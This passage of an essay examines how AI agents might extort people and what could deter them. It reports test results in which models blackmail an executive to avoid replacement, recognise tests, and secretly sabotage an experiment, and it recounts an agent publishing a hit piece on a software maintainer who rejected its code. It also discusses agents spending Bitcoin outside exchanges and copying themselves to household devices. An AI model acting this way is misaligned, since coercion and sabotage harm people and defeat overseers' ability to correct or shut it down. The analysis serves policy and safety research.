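GPT-4.1 scored 80% in the original study and 91% in the follow-up, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. But the improvement in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is far too large to dismiss for that reason. Their newest models in the study stayed at zero even when told that no human would review their actions. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in this test.

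A perfect score could also mean that a model has learned to recognise the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in all 100 runs. Anthropic did not publish full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The scenario has also been public since June 2025, so later models may have been trained on descriptions of it.

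*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical version of Anthropic's report, provides the best evidence that the improvement is at least partly real. The models in the study had their initial training before the blackmail test was published. Training them on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including blackmail, only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

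The researchers got an equally good result from a much smaller set of ordinary conversations in which users asked for advice about their ethical dilemmas. The AI faced no dilemma of its own in these conversations, so the models can't have improved just by memorising the right test response. Training directly on test-like scenarios, by contrast, lowered the measured rate without improving behaviour in a wider set of tests.

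When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. The rating covers far more than blackmail, and Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

### An attack on a software maintainer

The closest known case outside a test happened in February 2026. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected it because the project requires a person who understands any new code to be involved.

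The agent then researched Shambaugh online and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. It replied to the rejection with a link to the post, according to Willison (2026).

The agent's post argued that the project should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. In context, this was a demand to accept the change, not a demand for money. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. But it was not blackmail in the usual sense, because the agent published its accusations immediately instead of offering to keep quiet if he gave in.

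It is less clear how much a person was involved. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents with little supervision. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The operator told the agent to fix scientific software and blog about its work, and usually answered its questions with instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the agent's post before it went up.

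A file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. The agent could edit the file, so it may have written some of its own instructions.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the post while pretending to be an AI. The agent worked almost without a break for 59 hours and later published an apology, which fits the first explanation. But nobody can verify the operator's account, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

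The agent never asked for payment, but within two hours of the story spreading widely, somebody created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN, which could have given the operator a financial motive. Shambaugh thinks the coin's creators were more likely unrelated opportunists. Tracing its early sales might help show whether the operator was involved.

### When the demand isn't for money

Johnson could have given in to Alex just by sending an email to cancel the replacement, so there would have been no payment to trace or to block at an exchange. The American state bans would not have helped even if Summit Bridge were a public body. Florida's comes closest because it forbids complying in ways other than payment, but its definition of a ransomware incident refers to demands for money.

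When a model makes a threat to avoid being replaced, there is no money to launder, so the cash-out loss (f) drops out of the attacker's calculation. The ransom (R) becomes how much staying in place helps the model's goal, and the attempt (c) takes a few lines of text. That leaves only p, the chance that the victim gives in.

Giving in would also be harder to detect. A ransom in Bitcoin leaves a permanent public record, but a postponed software replacement looks like an ordinary management decision. The best evidence would be the company's own record of the emails its agent had sent, provided the agent couldn't alter or delete it.

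Controls designed for human insiders fit this problem better than payment controls do. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares a misaligned model to an employee who misuses authorised access, and warns that models may also secretly extend their access. A company could keep an email agent out of staff's private correspondence and require a person to approve messages that could do lasting harm. Anthropic recommends similar precautions and also advises companies to be careful about telling a model to pursue a goal strongly.

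### An agent with a wallet

An agent might ask for money because it needs it for something else. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested charging AI agents about $100 in Bitcoin for each code submission, and another wondered whether a determined agent would extort the fee from random people. Agents already run small businesses, including Project Vend, an office shop that Lynch and colleagues describe as profitable.

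Suppose an AI agent threatens to reveal an affair unless the victim sends it $10,000 in Bitcoin, which the agent plans to spend on renting computers. As with any other ransom, the victim's exchange could stop the payment if it knew about the threat, and investigators could trace the payment if it went through.

The agent might never need to cash out, though. If a hosting company, which rents out computers, accepted Bitcoin, the agent could pay it directly and avoid the exchanges that governments have focused on. The hosting company would then be the best place to intervene, because it could identify its customers, check incoming payments against lists of suspicious addresses and switch off the agent's computers.

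| Control | If a criminal uses a model | If an agent acts for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | May lead to an arrest | May lead to the agent's computers or its operator |
| Blocking exchanges | Makes it harder to turn the ransom into cash | Does little if the agent can spend Bitcoin directly |
| Payment ban | Applies if the law covers the victim | The same, but only if the demand is for money |
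| Cutting off computing | The criminal can start again elsewhere | May stop the agent, unless it has copies elsewhere |

An agent's money could be easier to seize than a criminal's. The agent has to use its wallet's private key to spend the money, so the key may well be stored on the computer where the agent runs. If that computer belongs to a hosting company in a cooperative country, a court could order the company to hand over a copy of everything stored on it.

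These advantages disappear if the agent runs somewhere authorities can't reach. MJ Rathbun ran on a virtual machine its operator had set up, and it used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. A future agent might not need to rent computers at all. Anthropic reports that its experiments suggest small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart TVs.

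Tracing would also deter much less, because its deterrent effect depends mainly on the threat of arrest and an agent can't be arrested. Fear of arrest could still persuade operators to supervise their agents more closely, but only if the law held them responsible for threats they did not order.

### Would a refusal rule deter a model?

A company could decide in advance never to give in to a threat from an AI system. Like a payment ban, this would lower p, but it would cover every kind of demand. It might also be easier to communicate than a ban. Kidnappers and hackers may not know a victim's policy, but a company can put the rule in its agent's instructions. It can then test the same model on thousands of simulated threats before deployment, which no government can do with criminals.

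The incentives are much less favourable to a refusal rule when the model acts on its own initiative. A criminal who expects a refusal can choose another victim or another line of work. Alex, the model, was minutes from replacement and had nothing else to try. Even a 1% chance that Johnson would give in served its goal better than no chance, so a refusal rule would deter the model only by convincing it that a threat could not work.

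Threatening the model with punishment has the same weakness. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* repeated Anthropic's tests on five newer models. One version told the models not to harm people and warned that they would be shut down if they did. Such warnings and threats did little, perhaps because a model that already expects to be shut down loses nothing by ignoring them. Giving the model a clear ranking of its goals worked better, especially when the ranking was more specific. The researchers ran each combination of model, scenario and goal only ten times, so small differences between versions are unreliable.

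Other results suggest that models respond more to being told what is right than to the risk of being caught. In *From 8B to Frontier*, GPT-4.1 blackmailed Johnson in 91% of ordinary runs, 71% of runs when told that a compliance team would review its actions, and 9% when told not to endanger human safety. Even the drop to 71% may not be a response to the risk of detection, because a model could take the mention of a compliance team as a hint to behave well.

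Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training had gaps, Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, deterrence would be even harder, because a model following a familiar plot may make a threat even when it is unlikely to succeed.

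None of these experiments told the model that its victim would refuse. A useful test would give Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still blackmails in 95% of runs, two versions of the same inbox. In one, company policy would require staff to report every threat and to go ahead with every replacement. In the other, it would let managers delay a replacement to avoid a scandal. If a low chance of success deters the model as it might deter a criminal, the model should make fewer threats in the first version. With 100 runs of each, a difference as large as 80% versus 95% would be unlikely to arise by chance.

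The rule also has to be credible, and Johnson has a personal reason to break it. He would suffer if the affair came out, while the company would bear most of the harm from keeping a dangerous agent. The company could reduce his incentive to give in by promising not to punish employees for anything an AI reveals about them. This would help him somewhat as a backup helps a ransomware victim, but it wouldn't protect his marriage.

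A stronger rule would take the decision away from Johnson. If cancelling a replacement required approval from several people who did not report to him, blackmailing him alone would not stop the replacement. The agent would need to have this information, or it might make the threat anyway.

Refusal can't help when a model does harm without making a threat. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed Johnson's wife about the affair, pretending to be an automated security system. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed it to the whole company. Lynch and colleagues found that in 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an AI experiment it had objected to. A model that expects its threats to fail might turn to methods like these, so a refusal rule would need to come with limits on what the agent can read and do.

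### Whom could a government sanction?

The law may be able to treat a model's threat as deliberate. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that the models' behaviour in Anthropic's tests is best read as showing something like a guilty mind, without claiming that the models have real intentions or experiences. But sanctions freeze the property of someone a government can identify, and a model is not a person or a firm.

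A government could sanction the agent's cryptocurrency address, but the agent could create another one for free. Sanctioning the company that developed the model would cut off all its honest customers and might not stop the agent, especially if it could run on a downloaded model. The operator is the most sensible target, provided investigators can find one. MJ Rathbun's operator was still anonymous when Shambaugh published the operator's account of events.

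Another reason to hold operators responsible for their agents' threats is that a criminal could otherwise set up an agent to extort people, collect the money and claim that the agent had acted alone. Investigators would then have to work out from chat logs and configuration files who had the idea, which Shambaugh could not do with certainty even after the operator came forward. Proving who controlled the wallet would usually be easier.
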